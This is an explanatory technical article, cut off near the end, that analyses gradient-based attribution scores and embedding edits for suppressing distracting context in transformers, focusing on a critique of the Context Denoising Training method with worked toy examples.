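# Editing token embeddings with gradient scores to suppress irrelevant context in transformers

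## How a token's embedding affects a prediction, and how gradients measure it

A transformer is a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all large language models are transformers. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It uses the whole prompt to do this, so irrelevant text can change the answer. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers called its token embedding. Some methods try to reduce the effect of irrelevant text by using gradients (derivatives that are also used to train neural networks) to estimate how strongly each embedding influences some output. They then alter the embeddings of certain tokens, or delete those tokens, and run the model on the result.

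Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, completes "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly and with confidence. When "Japan is in Asia." is placed before the same words, the probability of "Asia" rises (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Llama See, Llama Do*). The added sentence is true but irrelevant to Greece. A distractor is text like this, which the correct answer does not need but which may change the model's output. Critical tokens are those the correct answer depends on, above all "Greece" in this example. Niu and colleagues use the term contextual entrainment for the general tendency of tokens to become more probable after they have appeared in the context. A token that starts with a probability of one in 100,000 can become many times more probable and still be less probable than the right answer.

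### From embedding to output

The embedding of the token at position $i$ is a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. At each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector. This account follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

Information moves between positions only through attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, spread over 32 layers. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

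$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. A feedforward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the stream. In modern models, a normalisation step rescales the vectors to a standard size before each of these operations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

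In the Greece prompt, the embedding of "Asia" supplies a key and a value to every head in the first layer. At the last position, the word "of", each head gives "Asia" some weight, because a softmax over finite scores never returns exactly zero. The head therefore adds a multiple of the transformed value of "Asia" to the stream at "of". If that vector points in the direction that the output matrix associates with "Asia", the logit of "Asia" rises. "Asia" can also affect the prediction indirectly. An early layer may copy information from "Asia" to the position of "Greece", and a later layer may copy it from there to "of". Niu and colleagues have evidence that attention heads carry the effect. When they set the outputs of 36 heads to zero on questions about capital cities, the distractor lost most of its influence.

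An attention weight alone does not determine how much a token contributes to a head's output, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. If two tokens have the same value vector, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove more generally in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that once a sequence is sufficiently longer than the head's dimension (64 in the model they examined), the value vectors cannot all be linearly independent, and in general infinitely many sets of attention weights produce the same output.

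### Where the attention weight goes

Suppose that one head, at the last position, has attention scores of 2 for "Greece", 1 for "Asia" and 0 for the full stop. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the attention weights in the top row of the table. The other rows show the weights when the score of "Asia" falls to 0 and when a mask sets it to minus infinity.

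| Score of "Asia" | "Greece" | "Asia" | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| minus infinity | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 |

When the score for "Asia" drops from 1 to 0, its weight falls by about 0.138. Of that, 0.122 goes to "Greece" and the rest to the full stop. Both of their weights grow by the same factor, 1.183, because the ratio between two weights depends only on their own two scores. In general, if one token's weight falls from $a$ to $a'$, every other token's weight grows by the factor $(1-a')/(1-a)$, whether or not that other token is relevant.

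This looks favourable here only because "Greece" already had most of the weight. Suppose that in a long prompt the critical token has a weight of 0.05, one distractor has 0.25 and other irrelevant text has 0.70. Masking the distractor raises the critical token to 0.067 and the other irrelevant text to 0.933, so less than 0.02 of the freed 0.25 goes to the critical token. The calculation also holds the other scores fixed, which is reasonable for a single head in the first layer. In later layers, the other positions already contain information from "Asia", so editing its embedding also changes their queries and keys, and the softmax formula alone no longer predicts where the weight goes.

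### Scores from gradients

An editing method needs some way to pick its tokens. It uses an attribution score, a number that estimates how much one input token influences a chosen output. Let $f$ be that output, for instance the logit of "Asia", and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$: the vector of $d$ partial derivatives, one for each number in the embedding. If a small vector $\delta$ is added to $x_i$ and all else stays the same, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

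$$f(x_i + \delta) \approx f(x_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

Two common scores follow from this line. One is the gradient norm, $\lVert g_i \rVert$, which measures how sensitive the output is to the most effective small change in the embedding. Among all changes $\delta$ of a fixed small length $\varepsilon$, the one that raises $f$ most points along $g_i$, and it raises $f$ by $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$.

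Setting $\delta = -x_i$ removes the embedding by replacing it with the zero vector, and the expansion then predicts that $f$ falls by $g_i \cdot x_i$, a product known as gradient times input. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) also identifies it as the first-order Taylor term relative to an all-zero input. Unlike the norm, the product has a sign, so it can separate tokens that raise the output from tokens that lower it. Some implementations discard the sign. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, average the absolute values of the products in one version and take a norm in the other.

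Removing a whole embedding is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are also zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

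Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The index $k$ runs over the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is usually the sum of the scores for its own numbers. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the rise in $f$. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one, and a choice of baseline, for which they suggest the zero embedding in text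 models. Some theorems identify integrated gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

*Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the IG score as the product of an attention weight and the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Despite its similar name, the score differs from integrated gradients because it uses neither a path nor a baseline.

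### Two tokens by hand

A toy model with two tokens is enough to make the scores disagree. Let "Asia" have the embedding $u = (2, 0)$ and "Greece" the embedding $v = (1, 1)$, and let the logit of "Asia" as the next token be

$$f = u_1 v_1 + 3u_2 + v_2$$

At these values $f = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $(v_1, 3) = (1, 3)$, and with respect to $v$ it is $(u_1, 1) = (2, 1)$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline splits the product $u_1 v_1 = 2$ evenly between the tokens and also gives "Greece" the 1 from $v_2$.

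| Score | "Asia" | "Greece" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3.16 | 2.24 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Actual fall in $f$ when that embedding alone becomes zero | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Gradient norm is the only row in which "Asia" is more influential than "Greece". Its norm is large because the output is very sensitive to $u_2$, a coordinate where "Asia" has a zero. The norm measures how much the output could change if the embedding changed, including in directions where the token currently contributes nothing.

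Gradient times input exactly matches the fall in output from zeroing either token alone, because this $f$ is linear in each token taken alone. The two scores sum to 5, but zeroing both tokens lowers the output by only 3, because the product $u_1 v_1$ needs both tokens and gradient times input assigns it in full to each. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) split an output into effects that one input has by itself and effects that need several inputs together, and show that the fourteen methods differ mainly in how they divide these effects among the inputs. This choice matters quite a lot for a distractor. "Asia" affects the prediction in combination with a question about continents, so how much of the joint effect belongs to "Asia" is partly a convention.

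All of these scores depend on the target, the output whose gradient one takes. Suppose the logit of "Europe" in the toy model is $h = u_1 v_1 + 4v_2 = 6$. Then "Asia" raises both logits by 2, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. With the difference $f - h$ as the target, gradient times input for "Asia" is 0 instead of 2, though its gradient norm is still 3. Ferrando and colleagues describe such contrastive targets in their primer as a way to ask why a model predicts one token rather than another. In the real Greece prompt, the target could be the logit of "Europe", the difference between the two logits, or the log-probability of "Asia". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the rise in that log-probability to measure entrainment. The three targets may rank the tokens differently.

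Editing methods make this choice differently. Tang and colleagues use the loss on the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful replies, uses the log-probability of one fixed sentence, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." That target doesn't require a known answer, but it finds tokens that make the model agree, which is a narrower task than finding distractors. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these scores reliably picks out the distracting tokens.

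### The edits

A method can change the embeddings of its selected tokens in several ways. The table gives the new embedding for each, along with the first-order estimate of the resulting change in the target $f$, whose gradient is $g$.

| Edit | New embedding | Predicted change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient subtraction | $x - \eta g$, with step size $\eta$ | $-\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$ |
| Soft removal | $\beta x$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 | $-(1-\beta)\, g \cdot x$ |
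| Replacement by a neutral vector $n$ | $n$ | $g \cdot (n - x)$ |
| Hard removal | none, the token is gone | no formula, as the sequence is shorter |

Subtracting the gradient from a token's embedding works the same way as a training update to a model's weights. Subtracting the gradient of the loss on the correct answer makes that answer more probable, and subtracting the gradient of an unwanted output's log-probability makes that output less probable. A log-probability and its negative, the loss, have the same gradient norm, so the norm can't be used to detect a sign error.

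In the toy model, subtracting 0.1 times the gradient changes the embedding of "Asia" from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.9, -0.3)$, and the logit falls from 3 to 2. Soft removal with $\beta = 0.5$ changes the embedding to $(1, 0)$, and the logit also falls to 2. Soft removal takes away half of the token's original content, while gradient subtraction leaves nearly all of it in place. With gradient subtraction, 0.9 of the 1.0 fall in the logit comes from changing the second coordinate from 0 to $-0.3$. A fall in the output after gradient subtraction is therefore weak evidence that the token's own content has stopped mattering, because the edit may have added something that offsets it.

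In soft removal, the factor $\beta$ is a less direct control than the formula suggests. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so a vector and half of that vector come out the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In models that normalise before the attention heads, such as Llama 2, shrinking an embedding therefore barely changes the token's keys and values in the first layer. It does change the balance in the residual stream, where the first layer's outputs are added to a smaller vector and make up more of the total.

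Hu and colleagues describe hard removal as equivalent to $\beta = 0$. This is only approximately true, because a zero vector still occupies a position. In a head without bias terms, its key is zero, so its attention score is also zero. The second row of the softmax table shows this case, where the blank position keeps a weight of 0.107 and contributes a zero value vector. Deleting the token gives the third row, where "Greece" has a weight of 0.881, and moves all later tokens one position earlier. The blank position also does not stay blank, because the heads and feedforward networks add to its residual stream from the first layer on.

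Neutral replacement keeps the token's position but replaces its embedding with a neutral vector, such as an average embedding or, in models like BERT that are trained with a special token for hidden words, the embedding of that token. The aim is to keep the input similar to those the model was trained on. Ferrando and colleagues caution in the primer that replacing internal activations with zeros or noise can push a model into states it never normally reaches. The same concern applies to embeddings, since gradient subtraction and soft removal generally produce vectors that don't correspond to any word.

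Only hard removal leaves a prompt that can be written as text. It changes the input in the same way as ordinary deletion, which an editor or a separate relevance filter could do without gradients. The gradient score is used only to choose what to delete.

Masking attention changes the model's computation rather than its input. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) does this by adding minus infinity to chosen attention scores inside the softmax, in every head of a few neighbouring layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) cuts attention from the last position to particular earlier ones, one window of layers at a time, and measures how much the prediction worsens. Such a mask between "of" and "Asia" would still let information from "Asia" reach the answer through "Greece", or through layers outside the window. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds that, because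 a mask changes the computation, an experiment needs controls that block other connections in the same layers. For an embedding edit, the control is to apply the same edit to other tokens.

Steering methods intervene later still, changing the residual stream at a middle layer by adding a vector or replacing the stream's component along one direction. By then, attention heads have mixed information from other tokens into the vector at the position of "Asia" and copied some of the information from "Asia" to other positions. An edit to the embedding comes before this mixing, so it alters only one token, but the result affects every later layer.

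## Subtracting gradients from the embeddings of irrelevant tokens

In an October 2025 paper that later appeared at ICLR 2026, Tang and colleagues tried gradient subtraction on long prompts in which a few useful sentences lie among thousands of tokens of unrelated text. After they edited the embeddings of the unrelated text, the model gave nearly ten times as much attention to the useful sentences. They took this as evidence that the unrelated text had been drawing attention away from those sentences. However, the gradient they subtracted comes from the loss on the correct answer, so the edit should make that answer more probable whatever the edited text contains.

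### Facts hidden in unrelated text

The experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model from the Greece example further trained to follow instructions. It accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Real documents have no labels marking which tokens an answer depends on, so Tang and colleagues built their own prompts, of up to 64,000 tokens, in which they knew the position of every useful sentence. They started from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple statements about people, places and objects in long texts. Each of their questions requires three or four statements. In one example, Mary journeys to the office, gets an apple, journeys to the bathroom and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the bathroom, and the answer is "office".

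To build a prompt with four supporting statements, they cut unrelated text into ten equal chunks and placed the statements, in order, at randomly chosen points between chunks. They then scattered similar but irrelevant statements through the text, such as "Daniel picked up the football," using one to two for every supporting statement and putting at least one after the last supporting statement. They also inserted a few emojis to see how the model handles rare tokens. All prompts of the same length use the same unrelated text.

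Each prompt therefore contains supporting facts, interference facts, irrelevant documents and low-frequency words (the emojis). Tang and colleagues call both kinds of fact "critical tokens" because they are closely related to the answer. But the correct answer depends only on the supporting facts, and the interference facts are the part of the prompt most likely to mislead the model. By design, the edit leaves both kinds of fact unchanged and alters only the irrelevant documents and emojis, which are called the background below.

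The researchers labeled sentences "interference" based on how they wrote them, without measuring their effect on each prompt. In the apple example, the interference fact "Mike went to the office" doesn't mention the apple, but it repeats the correct answer, so contextual entrainment might make this distractor helpful.

### What the IG score measures

Let $L$ be the loss on the correct answer. Take one attention head, a token $i$ in the context and a position $j$ at which the model predicts part of the answer. The weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$ is $a_{ji}$, and the IG score is

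$$\text{IG}_{ij} = a_{ji}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ji}}\right|$$

The paper's formula transposes the attention-weight matrix but not the gradient matrix. The version above pairs each weight with its own gradient, which fits the accompanying description. To score one type of token, Tang and colleagues sum over the answer positions, average over the tokens of that type, and then average over all heads and layers.

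To first order, reducing the weight $a_{ji}$ to zero while holding everything else fixed would change the loss by about $-a_{ji}\,\partial L/\partial a_{ji}$. The IG score is the absolute value of this estimate, which ignores that the softmax in a real head would redistribute the freed weight to other tokens. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the score.

| Token in | Attention weight | Derivative of the loss | Effect on the loss of dropping the weight | IG score |
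|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting fact | 0.20 | −1.5 | rises by 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Interference fact | 0.15 | +2.0 | falls by 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Background | 0.20 | +0.01 | falls by 0.002 | 0.002 |

The background token has as much attention as the supporting fact, yet its score is 150 times smaller. The score's advantage over attention weights alone comes from the derivative $\partial L/\partial a_{ji}$, which is the dot product of the token's value vector with the gradient of the loss at the head's output. A token whose value vector hardly affects the answer therefore gets a low score even if the head gives it a lot of weight. Mohebbi, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that raw attention weights in encoder models (transformers that read a whole text at once) are not faithful to a model's decisions, because other components of each layer also mix information between tokens.

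The supporting fact and the interference fact get the same score, although one lowers the loss and the other raises it. The sign of the derivative would distinguish them, but taking the absolute value discards it. So the IG score can at best identify the tokens that affect the answer, without separating the distractors from the rest.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page, lists gradient saturation among the difficulties of attribution, and saturation also affects the IG score. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of a one-token answer is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so it is −0.5 at $p=0.5$ and −0.01 at $p=0.99$. Scores computed from a confident correct prediction therefore tend to be small for every token, and only their relative sizes are informative.

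The score also takes a lot of memory, because it needs the attention weights and their gradients for every pair of positions in every head. With eight GPUs of 92 GB each, Tang and colleagues could compute it for at most 12,000 tokens. A prompt of that length has 144 million pairs, so over 1,024 heads, at two bytes per number, the weights and gradients take about 295 GB each, out of 736 GB in total. At 64,000 tokens, the two together would need almost 17,000 GB. Any result that uses the IG score itself must therefore come from the shorter prompts in the paper's range, unless the team had larger machines for it.

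### Finding the facts with attention and with gradients

For comparison, Tang and colleagues measured which types of token receive the most attention. For each head and each step of the answer, they recorded which types were among the $k$ tokens with the largest attention weights. The table gives averages over all heads, separately for prompts the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Type of token | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
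|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Interference facts | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant documents | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Low-frequency words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When Tang and colleagues used only the 30 heads that retrieve the most relevant information, the values changed by at most 0.02. They conclude that the model attends heavily to irrelevant text whether or not it answers correctly. Both kinds of fact have IG scores far above the background, whether the answer is right or wrong. They report these scores only in a chart, and they describe a remarkable improvement in accuracy over attention-based detection but don't give a percentage.

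The paper's formula defines each attention value as the fraction of a type's tokens that the head attends to, and such fractions need not add up to 1. The values in each column of the table do add up to 1, which suggests that they are shares of the attended tokens, or that Tang and colleagues rescaled them. If they are shares, attention picks out the supporting facts better than the figures seem to show. Four supporting facts come to about 25 tokens, or 0.3% of a prompt of 8,000 tokens, so a share of 20% would be more than 60 times what their length alone would predict. The IG score is an average per token, so it doesn't understate the importance of a few short sentences in a very long text.

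High attention to irrelevant text may not be harmful either. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a less noisy form of attention, notes that uninformative tokens receive disproportionate attention but that some of them are critical for performance.

A second test is fairer because it compares individual tokens. Tang and colleagues compared the 30 tokens with the highest attention, the 30 with the largest gradient norm, and those selected by LongPPL, a method that identifies key tokens from how well the model predicts them. The high-attention tokens included many of the facts but also many irrelevant tokens. The LongPPL selection included few irrelevant tokens but left out supporting facts. The tokens with the largest gradient norm included the most facts and few irrelevant tokens. These results also appear only in a chart. They are decent evidence that gradients separate facts from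 background better than attention does on this task, but the test used the gradient norm of the embeddings, not the IG score.

Tang and colleagues use the gradient norm as a cheap substitute, and derive a proportional relation between the two for a model with one attention layer. The derivation is looser than that suggests. Consider one head and one answer position $j$. The embedding of token $i$ affects the loss through its key, which changes the attention weight, and through its value, which changes what the head copies. The gradient through the key has a length proportional to

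$$a_{ji}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ji}} - m_j\right|$$

where $m_j$ is the average of these derivatives over all tokens, weighted by attention. This is close to the IG score when $m_j$ is small. The gradient through the value has a length proportional to $a_{ji}$ alone, so by itself it would rank the tokens exactly as attention does. Tang and colleagues drop the value term. Their plot of the two quantities does show a roughly proportional relation, which is better support for the substitute than the algebra is. Still, a gradient norm mixes the IG score with the plain attention that it was meant to improve on.

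### The edit step by step

The procedure starts with a prompt and its correct answer. Tang and colleagues run the model, compute the loss on that answer and work backwards to get the IG score of each token. They treat every token whose score is below a threshold $t$ as noise. From the embedding $x_i$ of each of these tokens they subtract the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to that embedding, and then they run the model on the result:

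$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i - \eta\, g_i & \text{if the score of token } i \text{ is below } t \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They describe the gradients in this experiment only as "the corresponding gradients", but the only loss they define is the loss on the correct answer. They give neither the threshold nor the step size $\eta$ for this experiment. In Context Denoising Training, the training method they built on it, the threshold is the mean gradient norm of all tokens in the prompt, and the step size is 0.00005. With a mean as the threshold, almost any prompt contains some "irrelevant" tokens, even one with no distractors.

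After the edit, attention to the facts rose nearly tenfold, while attention to the irrelevant text fell only slightly. Both can happen because the irrelevant text had almost all of the attention to begin with. For example, if the facts' share of the weight in one head rises from 0.5% to 5%, the irrelevant text's share falls from 99.5% to 95%, which is a small relative change.

It is harder to see how the edit could do this by lowering the background's attention scores. In the example, the ratio of the two weights grows by a factor of 10.5, so the background's scores would have to fall by about 2.35 relative to those of the facts, since $e^{2.35} \approx 10.5$. In the first layer, the facts have the same keys as before. If the embedding at the answer position is also unchanged, the entire drop must come from thousands of slightly altered background keys. With the step size from the training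 method, moving an embedding by even 1% of its length takes a gradient 200 times as long as the embedding, and the edit selects tokens whose gradients tend to be small. Perhaps the step was much larger in this first experiment. Otherwise, most of the change probably arises in later layers, where information from the edited tokens has already reached the facts and the answer position and can alter their keys and queries. In that case, the edit changes how later layers compute attention between the answer position and the facts, which is different from removing noise.

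Tang and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets the step size in the training method. Attention to the facts rose significantly after the edit, before any training update. It rose more with larger learning rates, levelling off at a learning rate of around 0.00008. So the size of the edit matters, though this would be true under either explanation.

The stated reason for choosing these tokens is that the model has largely converged on the noisy ones, so their gradients show low sensitivity. This is an odd reason to edit them, because a low score means that, to first order, the token has little influence on the loss, so there is little to suppress. The best defense is that thousands of these tokens, each with a tiny effect, might do damage together. That is plausible, but scoring tokens individually doesn't test it.

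Before the edit, the background gets nearly the same share of attention when the model is right (0.71) as when it is wrong (0.72). The balance between the facts differs more. Supporting facts get 0.20 and interference facts 0.09 in the correct answers, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the wrong ones. If these were the weights of a single head, deleting the whole background from a prompt with a wrong answer would still leave more attention on the interference facts (0.54) than on the supporting facts (0.46). Tang and colleagues describe the tenfold rise for both kinds of fact together, so it doesn't establish that the balance moved towards the supporting ones.

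Tang and colleagues claim in the abstract that mitigating the noise can also "benefit subsequent predictions", but for the edit alone they report only its effect on attention. They don't give accuracy on the synthetic task before and after the edit. Their accuracy results come from models that they trained further, and training changes the weights as well as the inputs.

### Why the loss falls whatever the token means

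An improvement in the predictions would in any case be hard to interpret. Gradient subtraction is a step of gradient descent on the loss, and its first-order effect, summed over the set $S$ of edited tokens, is

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the loss on the correct answer falls unless all the gradients are zero. The formula contains nothing about what the tokens mean or whether they distract the model.

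Suppose a full stop in the background has the gradient $(0.3, -0.4)$. The squared norm is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, so with a step size of 0.1 the loss should fall by $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. The calculation would be the same for the word "apple" in a supporting fact if it had the same gradient.

A small model that produces this gradient shows what the edit does to the full stop. Suppose that only two answers are possible, "office" and "bathroom", and that the logit of "office" exceeds that of "bathroom" by

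$$z = c + w \cdot x, \qquad w = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Let the embedding of the full stop be $x = (1, 1)$, and let $c = -0.2$ stand for the rest of the prompt. The full stop then contributes $w \cdot x = 0.2$, $z$ is 0, and each answer has a probability of 50%. The gradient of the loss on "office" is $-0.5\,w = (0.3, -0.4)$. Subtracting a tenth of it moves the embedding to $(0.97, 1.04)$. The full stop now contributes 0.25, and the probability of "office" rises to 51.2%. The loss falls by 0.0247, close to the predicted 0.025.

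The full stop now has more influence on the answer than before, which is the opposite of the intended effect if the aim was to suppress an irrelevant token. Setting its embedding to zero would have removed its contribution, and the probability of "office" would have fallen to 45%.

Now suppose that someone had marked "bathroom" as the correct answer. The gradient is then $(-0.3, 0.4)$, with the same norm, and subtracting a tenth of it raises the probability of "bathroom" to 51.2%. Only the label differs between the two cases, so the edit adds some information about the supplied answer to the embedding of the full stop.

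The first-order estimate holds only for small steps. If the gradient changes quickly along the path, a step can overshoot and raise the loss. Let $\kappa$ be the curvature, the second derivative of the loss along the direction of the gradient. With second-order terms included, the loss falls by $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 (1 - \eta\kappa/2)$. For a step of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the first-order estimate of 0.025 shrinks to 0.0125, and at a curvature of 20 the fall disappears. But gradient descent is designed to lower the loss, so a fall isn't evidence that the edited tokens were harmful.

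The same reasoning applies to attention. The model needs the supporting facts to answer, so a change to the input can lower the loss by drawing more attention to them, and a descent step will tend to make such a change. A rise in attention to the supporting facts is therefore roughly what one would expect whether the edit steers the model towards a known answer or removes noise.

### The controls that would separate the explanations

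Some further edits would tell these explanations apart. The table lists them with their first-order effect on the loss for the correct answer.

| Edit | First-order effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Subtract the gradient from low-scoring tokens, as in the published experiment | falls |
| Subtract it from randomly chosen tokens | falls |
| Subtract it from the supporting facts | falls, and usually by more per token |
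| Move low-scoring tokens by the same distance in random directions | no change on average |
| Subtract the gradient for a wrong answer from low-scoring tokens | rises, if only two answers compete |

Tang and colleagues report none of the last four. The comparison with random tokens would test whether the selection matters. If attention to the facts rose nearly tenfold there too, the IG score would not explain the effect. The wrong-answer target would be the most informative. If the edit works by suppressing irrelevant context, it should help the correct answer even when the gradient comes from another target. If it instead adds the target answer to the embeddings, it should make the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

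The number of tokens would have to match as well, because a large group with small gradients can outweigh a small group with large ones. Suppose 10,000 background tokens each have a gradient norm of 0.01 and 50 fact tokens each have a norm of 0.1. Editing one fact token lowers the loss 100 times as much as editing one background token. But the sum of the squared norms is 1 for the background and 0.5 for the facts, so editing the entire background lowers the loss twice as much as editing all the facts. Without a matched comparison, the larger drop could look like a special benefit of cleaning the background when it comes only from editing more embeddings.

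The task's shortest prompts also provide a benchmark, because they contain the facts without any background and so show how the model attends and answers when the irrelevant text is gone. If the edit removes noise, attention and errors on an edited long prompt should come closer to those on the short version. The errors that interference facts cause in the short prompts should remain. If the edit fixed those too, that would suggest the answer was leaking in through the gradient.

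The findings about detection don't depend on these controls, because Tang and colleagues made those measurements before editing anything. On this task, with the correct answer supplied, gradients identify the facts better than attention weights do. The finding that changing some tokens' embeddings can greatly change the model's attention to others also holds without the controls. The missing experiments are needed to show that the low-scoring tokens had been hurting the model's performance, that the edit removed their influence, and that removing them would improve the answers.

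### When nobody knows the answer

The IG score and the subtracted gradient both depend on the correct answer, and someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model's prediction. Because the edit uses the answer, accuracy measured afterward would be a poor indicator of how the model performs on new questions.

Using the model's own first answer as the target instead only raises the probability of that answer. In the example with the full stop, suppose the model starts at 60% for "bathroom" when the correct answer is "office". A step of 0.1 with "bathroom" as the target raises its probability to about 61%. The edit would therefore reinforce errors caused by distractors, which are the ones a user would most want to fix. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed sentence as the target, but no single sentence can serve as the target for questions in general.

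A more cautious option would be to use the model's first answer only to score the tokens, and then delete the low-scoring ones, which doesn't push the embeddings towards that answer. But when the first answer is wrong, an interference fact that led to it would probably score high and stay in the prompt, while a supporting fact that the model didn't use could score low and be deleted. Tang and colleagues apply the edit only during training, when the data includes the correct outputs.

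## Training models on inputs cleaned with gradients

Two methods from 2025 use gradients to clean training prompts, then train the model on them. After training, the model runs on unedited prompts without computing gradients. Tang and colleagues developed Context Denoising Training for long documents. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed LeaF in *Learning to Focus* and tested it on mathematics and programming problems, which are much shorter.

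Cleaning could also backfire, because a model trained only on clean prompts gets no practice at ignoring the distractors that prompts will contain in use. The relevant test is therefore to compare its accuracy on unedited prompts with that of a model trained the same way without the cleaning.

### The steps of Context Denoising Training

The IG score needs too much memory here, since some training examples have 128,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore use the gradient norm of each embedding, which requires only one vector per token. An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the gradients for a 64,000-token prompt take up about 0.5 GB. Doubling the prompt length doubles this figure but quadruples the memory the IG score needs.

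Each training step has four parts:

1. Freeze the weights, run the model on the prompt, compute the loss on the correct output, and work backwards to the gradient $g_i$ of each token embedding $x_i$.
2. Compute the average gradient norm over all $n$ tokens of the prompt, $t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert$. Treat a token as noise if $\lVert g_i \rVert < t$ and as critical if $\lVert g_i \rVert \ge t$.
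3. Replace the embedding of every noise token with $x_i - \eta g_i$. The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate, 0.00001, times a strength $\beta$ of 5.
4. Unfreeze the weights, run the model on the edited embeddings, compute the loss on the correct output again, and update the weights to lower it.

Tang and colleagues call the quantity in the second part an L2-normalised gradient, but their formula computes the gradient's length. Normalising would scale every gradient to length 1, leaving no differences in length to compare.

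The average is an unreliable threshold because a few large values can raise it well above most of the others. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, one with a gradient norm of 10, four with 0.5 and five with 0.1. The average is 1.25, so the rule treats nine tokens as noise, even though four of them have norms five times as large as the other five. A threshold at the median, 0.3, would have separated those two groups. If a long prompt has a few tokens with very large gradients and thousands with small ones, the rule edits nearly all of it.

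What counts as noise also depends on the training data. In two of the three experiments, the model trains on books, which come with no question, and the loss normally covers every next word. A token's gradient then combines its effects on the predictions of all the text that follows, and a token near the end has little text left to affect. "Noise" here means a token that matters less than average for predicting the rest of the passage, even if the passage contains no distractor.

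Each training step changes the weights and therefore the scores, so the procedure recomputes the scores every time. Tang and colleagues compare this to expectation maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. The comparison is loose because expectation maximisation is proven never to worsen the fit from one round to the next, and they offer no such proof for their procedure.

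### What it did to long-context scores

Tang and colleagues trained three models. They used 10,000 book passages of 64,000 tokens each to train Llama-3-8B to handle 64,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and to train Llama-3.1-8B further. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,000 question-answering examples, most of which require several pieces of evidence from different passages.

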